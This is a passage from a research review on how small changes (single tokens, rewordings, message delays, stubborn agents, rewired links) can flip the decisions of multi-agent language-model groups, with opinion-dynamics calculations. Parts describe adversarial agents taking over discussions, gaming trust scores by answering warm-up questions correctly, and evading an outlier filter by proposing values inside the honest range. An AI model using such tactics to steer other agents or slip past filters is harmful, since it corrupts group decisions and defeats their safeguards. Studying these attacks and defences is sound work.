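The guarantee can also be very conservative. Suppose we know only that, within every three rounds, influence from agents with an attachment of at least 0.2 reaches everyone through links of at least 0.25. The theorem then covers only changes up to about 0.001.

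Luan, Razaq and colleagues (2026), in *Signed DeGroot–Friedkin Dynamics with Interdependent Topics*, come closer to the question of flips because they bound how far the influence weights themselves can move. In their model, agents discuss several related topics and may give one another negative weights. The disturbance affects how an agent's opinion on one topic depends on its opinions on the others. They assume that the eigenvalue 1 occurs only once and is separated from the rest by a fixed gap. If the disturbance is small enough, the influence weights shift by at most a constant times its size. Their conditions imply that the disturbance can be at most a quarter of the gap.

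In a DeGroot model, groups with a smaller spectral gap (1 minus the second eigenvalue) agree more slowly, but a much smaller change to a link can flip them, provided the discussion lasts long enough for them to agree. For example, two agents who start at 0.9 and 0.2 and give each other equal weight eventually agree on 0.55. If that weight is 0.25, the second eigenvalue is 0.5, and agent 1 has to move 1/12 of its total weight from itself to agent 2 to bring the group to the threshold of 0.5. If the weight is 0.01, the second eigenvalue is 0.98, and moving 1/300 is enough.

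Message delays can change the outcome even when the weights stay the same. Barkai and Morărescu (2026), in *How network perturbations distort agreement trajectories in LTI multi-agent systems*, study whether disturbed networks of linear agents in continuous time still agree, and on what. They prove that agents can still agree on a constant value however long the delays are, provided each link's delay is constant, but that agreement on an oscillating path can fail with arbitrarily small delays. Opinion groups normally settle on constant values, so the first result suggests that constant delays won't stop them from agreeing, but it doesn't show that they will agree on the same value as they would without delays.

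In the discrete DeGroot example, it doesn't. Suppose agent 3's messages reach agent 2 τ rounds late, and agent 2 keeps rereading agent 3's first message until the next one arrives. Extending the conservation law to include messages still on their way gives a final opinion of

(0.55 + 0.0375τ) / (1 + 0.125τ)

| Delay in rounds, τ | Final opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.482 |

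Delaying one link by three rounds therefore flips the group. Because of the delay, agent 2 reads agent 3's first opinion several times, which gives that opinion extra influence. Something similar could happen in experiments like those of Probine and colleagues, where agents read a random mix of old and new posts.

*Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) works directly with a group's average opinion. It assumes Friedkin-Johnsen averaging with known weights, a network in which everyone can influence everyone else through some chain, and at least one agent with some attachment to its fixed inner opinion. Only these inner opinions, which here are the agents' first opinions, are uncertain. Once opinions settle, their average is a weighted sum of the inner opinions, and an agent's "contribution" is its inner opinion multiplied by its weight in this sum. If an adversary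 can reduce inner opinions by a limited total percentage, the most damaging strategy is to start with the agent that contributes most.

In the three-agent example with s = 0.8, the weights are (0.267, 0.467, 0.267) and the contributions are 0.24, 0.233 and 0.08. Agent 1 needs the smallest percentage reduction in its opinion to reach the threshold, 22.2% compared with 22.9% for agent 2. But agent 2 needs a much smaller absolute reduction, 0.114 compared with 0.2 for agent 1. A flip margin therefore means little unless one also states how the change is measured.

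Theologis and colleagues use this worst case to choose how stubborn each agent should be. Without uncertainty, giving all the influence to the agent with the highest opinion produces the highest average, but the group then depends entirely on that agent. Their robust solution either still relies on one agent or spreads influence so that several agents contribute equally to the average. If an adversary could reduce any one of the three example opinions to zero, the best choice would give agent 1 a weight of 0.36 and agent 2 a weight of 0.64. The average would still fall to 0.32 in the worst case, so no choice of stubbornness could keep this group above 0.5.

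## How small a change of wording has changed a real group's outcome?

In averaging models, a disturbance is a change to opinions or weights, but people who run language-model groups mostly change words. The smallest text change that has altered a group's final decision in an experiment is a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. Some groups on commercial servers reach different decisions even when nobody changes anything.

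### One token

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B discuss three options for how a country should pay for universal health coverage. The discussion lasted 20 rounds. In each turn, an agent added an argument and its stated preferences to a transcript that later agents read.

Before writing a token, the model gives every possible token a score. The team ran their own copy of the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so reruns without any intervention reproduced the original text exactly. The token margin is the gap between the two highest scores. When it is small, a slight change inside the model can make it pick the second-ranked token instead.

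The team did not edit the text. At one chosen token, they displaced the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers in a late layer:

h → h + ε × (length of h) × v

The vector v is a unit vector, and ε ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 makes the displacement as large as the state itself. The model then continued writing normally, and the team counted a "branch" if the text differed from the original within the next ten tokens.

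Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 runs, and high-margin controls in none of 2,560. An eighth of the low-margin runs had ε = 0 as a check, and 13.5% of the rest, which had a nonzero displacement, branched. More than half of the branches came from ε = 1, and the rate for displacements of up to 0.1 was 4.4%. Displacements that shrank the margin produced a branch 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those in the opposite direction. The contrast between low and high margins also held for five other policy questions and for a smaller Qwen model.

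Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let 15 of the low-margin branches run to the end of the discussion. The later text differed in all 15. A preference or decision also changed in four, and in three of those four the committee made a different final decision. These branches were selected, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token changes a decision.

The paper calls the larger displacements stress probes because their sizes aren't based on changes that occur in ordinary use, such as rounding differences between chips or an edited prompt. They can locate a weak point but can't measure how often something will disturb it. The experiment also had no single-agent comparison, so it doesn't show that discussion makes a changed token matter more.

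### Identical prompts

Exact reruns are harder to get on commercial servers. In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) set GPT-4.1-mini's temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable. When they sent the same prompt 20 times, the text and the stated preferences still varied in 40% to 50% of trials. They attribute the variation to small arithmetic differences between the servers' chips.

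The team ran the same five-agent committee 20 times on a question about immigration rules. One agent was the chair, and the others were told to defend welfare, rights, equity and security. Nine of the 20 runs did not reach the most common decision. Without roles, all 20 runs reached the same decision. All 20 also reached the same decision when the team removed only the chair's instructions, which were to synthesise views and help the committee reach consensus, but the typical time to a majority rose from two rounds to 16.

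To measure how runs separate, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and took the mean distance between all pairs of runs, D(t). They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. The slope, λ, is meant to resemble a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a system's paths from two nearly identical starting points move apart. In a chaotic system that rate is positive, so a tiny gap grows exponentially until it is as large as the system allows.

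The next table gives λ for the health-financing question. The last column gives the growth in distance between rounds 3 and 20 that the slope implies. The final row is a calculation for comparison. It assumes that runs start identical and each round only adds fresh random noise, in which case D(t) grows with the square root of t.

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
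| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |
| Accumulating noise, no amplification | 0.051 | 2.4 times |

A positive slope is therefore not enough to show chaos. When the agents had roles, nine of the 12 policy questions gave slopes below 0.051, which noise could produce without any amplification by the discussion. The steeper slopes are harder to attribute to noise, but distances that grew in proportion to time would give a slope of about 0.10, so even 0.095 doesn't establish exponential growth. The team's shuffling test (p < 0.001) shows that distances grew on the immigration question, but any steady growth would pass that test.

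The servers also add new noise at every call, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes how an initial gap changes. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies single models reasoning step by step, reports that the internal states of two runs draw closer while their tokens match and jump apart once a token differs. It concludes that no robust overall exponent can be estimated because tokens are discrete. Shimao and colleagues themselves describe λ as an empirical index of instability, and their committees are better described as hard to reproduce than as chaotic.

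λ is also a weak indicator of decisions. It was 0.030 both when the chair had no instructions and across six rewordings of the question, but all 20 runs without instructions made the same decision, while two of the six reworded runs differed from the majority.

### How far repeated debates differ

In other experiments, repeated runs of the same debate often move closer together. Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues, in *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*, typically ran each debate 50 times for 40 rounds, with two or three agents arguing over deliberately neutral choices such as left hand or right hand. They plotted each debate's position in a triangle or square whose corners are the possible answers, and measured the spread of positions across runs. Between turn 2 and the end, the spread fell in 11 of 14 combinations of model and set-up. For two Llama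 3.2 3B agents, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16.

Part of this fall in spread comes from how a debate's position is measured. The position is the average of all the answers so far, so late answers hardly move it, and the spread would shrink even if agents went on answering at random. The cases where the spread grew are therefore more informative. It rose from 0.14 to 0.24 among three Llama 3.2 1B agents, and from 0.07 to 0.13 among three Gemma 3 4B agents with a fourth answer available.

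Lowering the temperature does not reliably remove such differences. On the immigration question, λ was 0.084 at a temperature of zero and 0.082 at 0.7. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) also reports that runs still differed in meaning at temperature zero, and that runs of Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini differed more at zero than at some higher temperatures.

### Rewording the question

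To count as an effect of wording, a difference in outcomes has to be larger than the differences between identical runs. Shimao and colleagues wrote six versions of the immigration question, including a formal one, a conversational one and one with near-synonyms. GPT-4o rated every pair at least 8.5 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. The committees that read the conversational and passive-voice versions chose a points system, and the other four chose the humanitarian option.

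Shimao and colleagues take this to confirm that surface wording affects collective decisions. But they ran each version only once, and nine of 20 runs with identical wording departed from the most common decision, so two in six is no more than expected from server noise alone. The slope λ was also lower across the six versions than across identical reruns, which they read as a sign that rewording disturbs the committee less than server noise does. That can't be right as it stands, because the reworded runs had server noise too. The slope may be lower because runs that begin further apart have less room to separate, and six runs give only a rough estimate of it. Twenty runs of each version would settle whether the wording mattered.

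### Changing how every message sounds

Dhayalkar avoided this problem with simulations that have no random differences between matched runs. In the test of single updates, the agent saw a peer's number in one of four framings. The neutral one was "My estimate is 80%." The assertive one presented the peer as certain, and the hedged one as guessing. The verbose one added words about the peer taking part in the same task, without changing how confident the peer sounded. Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, changing only the framing and keeping the network, first opinions and order of encounters fixed.

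| Model | Neutral (7 words) | Assertive (15) | Hedged (19) | Verbose (21) | Average spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
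| Gemma-2 9B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

The four middle columns give the final mean opinion, averaged over all starting conditions and claims. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of a matched group's four outcomes. It averaged 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model, and reached 0.85. Opinions run from 0 to 1, so a spread above 0.5 means one framing left the group below 0.5 and another left it above. Changing only the wording therefore flipped at least one simulated group for six of the eight models.

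Oddly, for seven of the eight models, assertive messages led to lower final confidence in the claim than neutral ones, whatever number the messages contained.

This comparison used no real groups, and Dhayalkar checked the fitted rule behind the simulations against real groups only with neutral messages. A small error in the rule could build up over 30 rounds, just as a small framing effect does. The change in wording is also larger than it looks, because it affects every message in every round. In the averaging models, any lasting pull, however weak, can flip a group. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between neutral and assertive messages is 0.28 after 30 rounds, or less than 0.01 per round. Running the 12-agent groups again with assertive messages would be an easy way to test the rule.

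### Rewriting the prompt

The largest effect of wording in real interactions came from changing how a prompt described the agents. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompt gave the agents a strategic character, written in either a plain or a descriptive style. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated in 98% of moves under the plain version and 23% under the descriptive version. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points.

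Other models reacted less evenly. Switching between three persona formats changed the result by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk had a smaller effect, at most 19 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Claude.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether interaction amplifies the effect of wording. Changing the wording from plain to descriptive moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average when it played against four simple programs, compared with 75 when it played against another GPT-5.2 agent. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek's effect was 9 points smaller against another agent. However, three of the four programs ignored their opponent's moves, so they could not retaliate. The two-agent game presumably also changed both players' prompts instead of one. Testing one agent can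 therefore badly underestimate the effect on a pair, but these results don't show that conversation in general amplifies the effect of wording.

The game measured cooperation rather than stance, and it may be unusually easy to tip because one betrayal can lead to another. In the team's other experiment, 100 agents on a simulated social network kept fixed stances, so rewording could not have flipped the group. But writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points did change how strongly agents interacted with others of similar stance.

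### Different paths to the same end

Other evidence suggests that conversations tend to settle into similar patterns despite this sensitivity. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between two agents on 20 controversial topics. They converted every response to an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected how a model talks more than the subject. When two copies of one model debated, their responses started in much the same region as other models' and then moved to an end region typical of that model. Selected debates ended in similar regions when the team repeated them with three random seeds. Each model also kept its own end region when the agents had no assigned sides.

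The paper's separation score adds little to this, and the repeated runs are better evidence. The score is the average squared distance between two models' endings, divided by the average squared distance of one model's endings from their own centre. It cannot be below 1, and it would be 2 for two models whose endings had the same distribution. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2.

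Agents can also reach an end region without sharing a stance, because much of what distinguishes the regions is style, such as Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself. When different models debated each other, some agents softened toward neutral, GPT agents assigned to oppose a topic became more supportive, and Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. All debates on a topic opened with the same neutral statement, so they are only a limited test of whether groups return to the same region from different starting points.

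For stances, the better evidence comes from groups that began far apart. Yang's Qwen groups reached the right percentage of water on Earth from any starting mean. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority. Changing a word early in such a discussion could alter every later message without altering the result. Likewise, in 12 of the 15 token branches that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed, the text stayed different but the decision did not change.

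So a small change can greatly alter a group's path without changing its final stance, or barely alter the path and still reverse the stance. Two runs that end at 0.55 and 0.95 are far apart but have the same stance, while two that end at 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical but have opposite stances. Measures of distance between runs, such as D(t), don't show whether the stances differ.

Many groups have two stable outcomes. For Gemma 3 27B, this was true of more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opposing opinions, according to a fitted rule with a majority force β and a lean h:

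probability of choosing A = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where m is the current majority for A on a scale from −1 to 1. A new prompt could change h. Suppose β is 2 and the old wording has no lean, so a large group can settle with 98% of agents choosing B. As the wording favours A more, the majority for B shrinks slowly to about 85% and then collapses. The collapse comes when an agent who sees an evenly split group would choose A 74% of the time. A smaller lean leaves the settled majority in place.

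### How large is a change of wording?

A flip margin has to be measured in some unit. Weights and opinions are numbers, but a change of wording has no natural unit. Adding just the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning, and rewriting every sentence may change nothing important.

| Unit | Advantage | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or words changed | Anyone can count them | Length says little about effect |
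| Embedding distance | Picks up changes in meaning and style | Texts with opposite stances can lie close together |
| Shift in one agent's opinion | Uses the same scale as the averaging models | Misses changes in how agents weigh one another |

In Dhayalkar's simulations, the number of added words was a poor guide to how far the outcome moved. Verbose messages were 14 words longer than neutral ones and moved the average outcome by at most 0.10, while assertive messages were only eight words longer and moved it by up to 0.33. Token margins have the same problem on a smaller scale, since most changed tokens are filler and only a few affect the argument.

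Embedding distance has a different problem, which is that it may mix style with position. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the responses of Grok and its opponents became similar in embedding space while their stances remained different. Embedding distance could therefore be larger for a change of tone than for a change of side.

The shift in one agent's opinion is the most useful of the three. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) scored how strongly agents endorsed 56 human values, from 0 to 10, then added messages from agents with extreme views to one agent's prompt. They divided the change in the system's final answers by the shift in that agent's opinion. The ratio allows comparison between networks, although it uses the shift they intended rather than the one they achieved.

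The coupling gain is how strongly an agent's score follows the average score of the messages it reads. Averaged over the 56 values, the measured gain ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If each layer of agents reads only the layer before, a gain of 0.59 would leave about a fifth of a disturbance after three layers, and a gain of 0.28 about a fiftieth. In tests on values with gains of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, disturbances faded faster when the gain was lower.

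Under DeGroot averaging, a shift in an agent's first opinion moves the group's opinion by that shift multiplied by the agent's network weight. This calculation fails when wording changes the weights instead. A message that sounds certain may change how readers respond to it without changing its writer's opinion. The Prisoner's Dilemma results are another reason for caution, because the same rewording affected pairs more than single agents for three models and less for the fourth.

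Whichever of these units is used, the report also needs to state how often the change acts, because rewording one message is a very different disturbance from rewording a prompt that every agent rereads each round. The shift also has to be distinguishable from the variation between identical runs. If an agent's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, 20 runs of each wording can reliably detect only shifts above roughly 0.06 to 0.09. A group closer than that to the threshold could flip after a rewording whose effect on a single agent was too small to detect.

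## How many stubborn agents or altered links does it take?

Besides rewording prompts, one can disturb a group by making some agents refuse to change position or by changing who reads whom. In experiments and simulations, the share of stubborn agents needed to turn a group has ranged from one in 10,000 to every agent. The range narrows somewhat if one measures the share of attention these agents receive instead of how many there are.

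### One agent against the rest

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* works out when a single committed agent dominates, meaning that its position makes up more than half of the group's final average. Suppose every other agent has attachment a and puts a share α of its remaining weight on its own last opinion, with the rest going to what it reads. The paper combines these numbers into an "effective peer pull":

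ψ = (1 − a)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − a)α]

The numerator is the agent's total weight on others, and the denominator is that weight plus a. If its neighbours never changed their opinions, the agent would settle at ψ times their average opinion plus (1 − ψ) times its own first opinion.

Let w be the share of its attention to others that an agent gives the committed agent. In a fully connected group, the committed agent dominates however large the group is if

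w > (1 − ψ)/ψ

In a star, where a central hub exchanges messages with every other agent and the outer agents (the leaves) read only the hub, a committed leaf dominates if its share of the hub's attention satisfies

w > (1 − ψ²)/ψ²

The leaf needs more attention because its influence has to pass through the hub and then another leaf, and each mixes in its own first opinion.

For example, if a = 0.1 and α = 0.5, each agent puts 0.45 of its weight on its own last opinion and 0.45 on others, so ψ = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. In the fully connected group, the committed agent needs 22% of everyone's attention (0.1/0.45, the ratio of a to the weight on others). If it is a leaf, it needs 49% of the hub's attention. With no attachment, both thresholds are zero. A committed hub has no attention threshold because the leaves read nobody else. It dominates a large group whenever ψ is above one half.

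These thresholds assume that the committed agent keeps the same share of attention as the group grows. If agents divide their attention equally, that share shrinks, and in the example one committed agent dominates only groups of seven or fewer.

A committed agent can often flip a group's stance without dominating the final average. If every other agent is certain of the opposite stance, the committed agent needs half the weight in that average. If the others start at an average of 0.55 and the committed agent is at 0, it needs only one eleventh. With the same a and α and equal attention, it has that much weight in a group of 50.

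### How well the experiments matched

In the paper's six-agent discussions, one agent defended a wrong answer. The team counted how often another agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right without interference. The next table compares the results with the example above, assuming equal attention.

| Position of the committed agent | Its calculated share of the final average | Measured success rate |
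|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected group | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their order is comparable. The order agrees with the theory, and it held across six families of language models. This supports the theory in general but doesn't test its thresholds. Testing those would require estimating ψ and w in each group and checking whether takeovers begin at the values the formulas give.

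The same formulas suggest three remedies, each with a drawback. Going from four agents to eight generally lowered the success rate, but in a fully connected group it also raises the number of messages agents read per round from 12 to 56. Adding agents helped least against a committed hub, whose share of the final average never falls below ψ.

Raising attachment makes agreement harder. In a fully connected group, two ordinary agents keep 1 − ψ of their initial difference, which is 18% in the example. Preventing a committed agent from dominating a large group, however much attention it gets, requires ψ to be at most one half, which leaves at least half of every initial disagreement in place. In practice, prompts that made ordinary agents more stubborn or more persuasive usually helped, and persuasiveness helped most consistently. Ministral 3 14B remained highly vulnerable under every prompt.

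To reduce trust in unreliable agents, a central program scored each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers, then attached a trust weight to every message and told the agents reading it to follow that weight. For Qwen3-235B, the success rate fell from 0.22 to 0.03. But when a committed agent answered the warm-up questions correctly, it received a high weight, and the rate rose to 0.61. Rescoring agents on a random fifth of the later questions lowered the rate to 0.08. For GPT-5 mini, the same rescoring left it at 0.35, well above the 0.19 without any trust weights. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it is hard to apply to a discussion of a topic like remote work.

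### Ten percent that barely moved the average

Dhayalkar found that committed agents had much less influence in simulated groups of 10,000. Up to 10% of the agents were committed, meaning that the program reset their opinion to 0.95 after each of the 30 rounds. They moved the final average by at most 0.15, and often prevented agreement rather than winning the others over.

| Model | Groups that agreed, no committed agents | Groups that agreed, 10% committed |
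|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 91% | 17% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 91% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 100% | 83% |

Part of the lost agreement may come from Dhayalkar's definition of agreement as a standard deviation below 0.12. Suppose 90% of the agents hold the same opinion m and the committed 10% hold 0.95. If the calculation includes the committed agents, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − m), which exceeds 0.12 whenever m is below 0.55. A group could therefore fail the test even if every persuadable agent agreed. This probably doesn't explain all of Llama's fall to zero, because Llama groups end high on the true claim, so the committed agents would add little to the spread there.

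The small effect on the average needs a different explanation. Committed agents in a DeGroot group win the others over only eventually, and 30 rounds is too short for a 1% minority to have much effect. But the short run doesn't explain why a 10% minority had so little effect, if each agent gives a weight of 0.2 or more to the one neighbour it reads. With a weight of 0.5, a 10% minority would move the others 5% of the remaining distance to 0.95 per round, taking the group from 0.5 to 0.85 in 30 rounds. With a weight of 0.2, the group would still reach about 0.70.

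The models' own drift explains more. Suppose each agent is pulled toward its own view of 0.3 with a weight of 0.1, and toward the neighbour it reads with a weight of 0.3. If a tenth of what it reads comes from agents committed to 0.95, their pull has a weight of only 0.03, and the other agents settle at 0.45 instead of 0.3. In groups that were already drifting upward, such as those of the two smallest Qwen models, agents committed to 0.95 could change little. Agents committed to the low end would have tested those models better, but the simulations didn't include any.

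An own-view pull also changes the takeover threshold, because it anchors an agent just as attachment does. In a fully connected group, the threshold becomes (a + p) divided by the weight on others. With the weights that Probine and colleagues fitted, this exceeds 1 in all nine cases. The fits therefore imply that no single agent could have dominated a large group, even with everyone's full attention, but they probably understate social influence.

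The messages differed too. Dhayalkar's agents read only a bare number from one random neighbour per round, so they could not notice that a committed agent kept repeating itself, and that agent never gave a reason. The committed agent in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* argued for its answer and rebutted objections. It was also one of only five peers each other agent had, or the only one when it held the hub. The two results are therefore compatible. However, Dhayalkar's result rests on a fitted rule that was tested on real groups of 12 only without committed agents. Adding one or two committed agents to those groups would be an easy check.

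### Overturning an agreed name

Once agents playing the naming game have settled on a shared word, a large enough committed minority can replace it. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites theoretical estimates that this minority must make up 10% to 40% of the group. In the paper's own experiments, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the language model, according to Passaro and colleagues. In experiments with people, it was 25%.

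Choosing a word differs from averaging an opinion because agents can't settle on anything between the two words. An agent that has nearly changed its mind still says the old word, so the agents it meets see no sign of the change. Suppose each uncommitted agent follows the earlier rule with two stable outcomes, which cubes the odds m/(1 − m), where m is now the share of the whole group using the new word. If everyone else starts with the old word, the committed minority must exceed exactly 25% of the group to win over nearly all of them. The match with the human experiments is a coincidence. With 24% committed, only about 6% of the others switch, while with 26% nearly all eventually do. Under averaging, the difference between 24% and 26% hardly matters, because either minority eventually wins everyone over if there is no attachment or own-view pull, and with attachment the final average shifts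 only slightly.

Passaro and colleagues tested where a stubborn minority has to be placed to flip a group. In their simulated groups of 10,000 agents, a fixed share always said one word, and the rest started out agreeing on the other. The critical share is the smallest one that flipped the group in at least half of 200 runs. Each run could last up to 100,000 rounds, so time was much less of a limit than in Dhayalkar's simulations.

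On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median critical share was 2.6% when the committed agents were these hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. The order was the same in every condition tested. On a network with more evenly distributed links, the differences were smaller, with medians of 6%, 13% and 15% respectively.

Counting links instead of agents nearly removes the difference. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average about 55 links, compared with 8.6 for all agents. If each link is equally likely to host the next meeting, these hubs fill about 16% of the places in all meetings. A random 16% of agents fill about the same share, and the least-connected 35%, with four or five links each, fill roughly 17%. This suggests that hubs are powerful mainly because other agents meet them so often. The percentages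 of agents are medians across four language models and many word pairs, so the match may be looser in individual cases.

The language model's own preference matters as much as position. In fully connected groups of Llama 3.1 70B, the median critical share was 24% for the word that groups tend to choose on their own and 0.2% for the other word. For some pairs on networks with hubs, between one and 32 agents out of 10,000 were enough. Some Llama groups abandoned the agreed word with no committed agents. Seven conditions required every agent to be committed, all of them with the minority placed on the least-connected agents. Sparse networks were usually easier to tip than fully connected ones. For Phi-4's preferred word, the median fell from 29% in fully connected groups to 13% when each agent had four neighbours, but for Llama's preferred word it rose from 24% to 31%.

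### Disturbances that stop

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested temporary disturbances rather than the constant pressure of a committed minority. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-32B first agreed on a made-up word. For the next ten rounds, 10%, 30% or 50% of the agents saw a false history of three past meetings in which one partner had used a different word. The researchers then removed the false history and let the group continue for 80 more rounds.

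The effect depended heavily on the record's position in the history. All 36 groups lost their unanimity at least briefly when the record came last, but when it came first, only 10 of the 18 groups using the 14B model did, and none of the 32B groups. Even when half the agents had the record at the end of their history, only about three of the ten agents were using the other word at the peak. Every group returned to the original word and kept it for the last 20 rounds.

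DeGroot averaging has no such recovery. In the naming game, an agent that strays meets partners who nearly all use the old word, and its memory soon fills with that word again. The disturbance experiment may overstate how robust these groups are, because its ten opening rounds of uniform evidence may have made agreement unusually firm. In ordinary runs with memory but no planted record, groups of the 14B model always reached agreement but later lost it, and none stayed unanimous for the last 20 rounds.

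A unanimous group may also be less settled than it looks. The team recorded each agent's probability of choosing each word, as well as the word it chose. In 12% of the rounds in which all agents said the same word, the agents' probabilities still fell into separate clusters.

### Changing who meets whom

Saab and Abdallah also changed the links while keeping the agents the same. Ten agents drawn from four small language models met in pairs for 200 rounds. One rule paired only agents with similar preferences, which left some agents without a partner for long stretches. When agents remembered past meetings, 17% of runs under this rule ended in agreement. Shuffling partners among the agents that did take part raised this to 25%, and spreading the same number of meetings over all ten agents raised it to 62%.

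Even when all ten agents met someone in every round, none of 27 runs reached agreement if agents were always paired with the most similar partners available. Pairing agents from disagreeing clusters led to agreement in 14 of 18 runs with memory.

These changes had more effect on whether groups agreed than on what they agreed on. On 100 difficult exam questions, six copies of Qwen2.5-7B ended unanimous 26% of the time when similar agents met, and about 42% of the time under three other rules. Their accuracy stayed between 33% and 34% throughout.

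Changing the links between agents can reverse a group's choice, though Passaro and colleagues rarely saw this. In one case, fully connected groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" rather than "he", but when each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 95% of the time. That is a very large change to the network, and neither study looked for the smallest change in links that would flip a group.

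### Discarding extreme opinions

Engineers have long known how to reach agreement in a network when some members are faulty or hostile. If B of N fully connected agents may send anything, an algorithm can guarantee agreement among the rest if and only if N is at least 3B + 1. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether language models agree under these conditions. Fifteen honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B tried to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50, while hostile agents tried to keep them apart by proposing very high or very low numbers. With 15 honest agents, an algorithm can guarantee agreement despite up to seven hostile ones.

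The honest agents often failed to agree even when the number of hostile agents was well within that limit. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, they agreed in seven of ten runs with no hostile agents, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. Giving them 30 rounds instead of ten didn't reliably help. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, because a prompted language model may not follow such an algorithm.

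Anand and Pappas then put a standard filter between the messages and the honest agents. In each round, it works as follows.

1. Collect the numbers that all agents proposed in the previous round.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Remove the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the number of hostile agents to guard against.
4. Show the agent only the remaining numbers, and let it propose its next one.

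With the filter, groups agreed in all ten runs with two hostile agents and in all ten with four. Using the filter doesn't require knowing which agents are hostile, and f can be larger than the number of hostile agents. With f set to 6, groups agreed in every run with zero, two or four hostile agents.

Even with no hostile agents, unfiltered groups agreed in only six of ten runs. With 15 agents and f = 6, the filter leaves three numbers, the same three for every agent. Some of its benefit therefore comes from making the task easier rather than from blocking hostile messages. In a second network, which was not fully connected, each agent filtered only its neighbours' messages. Groups there usually agreed without the filter, so it added little.

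The filter is better at helping the group agree than at preventing hostile agents from changing its stance. As long as f is at least the number of hostile agents, every number left after filtering lies between the lowest and highest honest ones, but hostile agents can still choose where in that range the group ends up. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. Their hostile agents didn't know about the filter and pushed toward extreme values, which it removes.

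Suppose five honest agents propose 21, 24, 27, 29 and 33, which average 26.8, and two hostile agents propose 1 and 49. With f = 2, the filter leaves 24, 27 and 29, which average 26.7. If both hostile agents propose 22 instead, the filter leaves 22, 24 and 27. The average then falls to 24.3, below the midpoint of 25, even though the filter worked as designed.

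## Have stability margins been computed for real groups, and did they hold?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 derive guarantees for groups of language-model agents, such as a limit on how strongly a fact-checker can correct the agents before their opinions start to swing. The papers test some of these guarantees on simulated agents and report related experiments with real language models. None of them measures a real group, predicts the smallest change that would flip its shared stance, and then tests changes just below and above that size.

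### A checker that responds late

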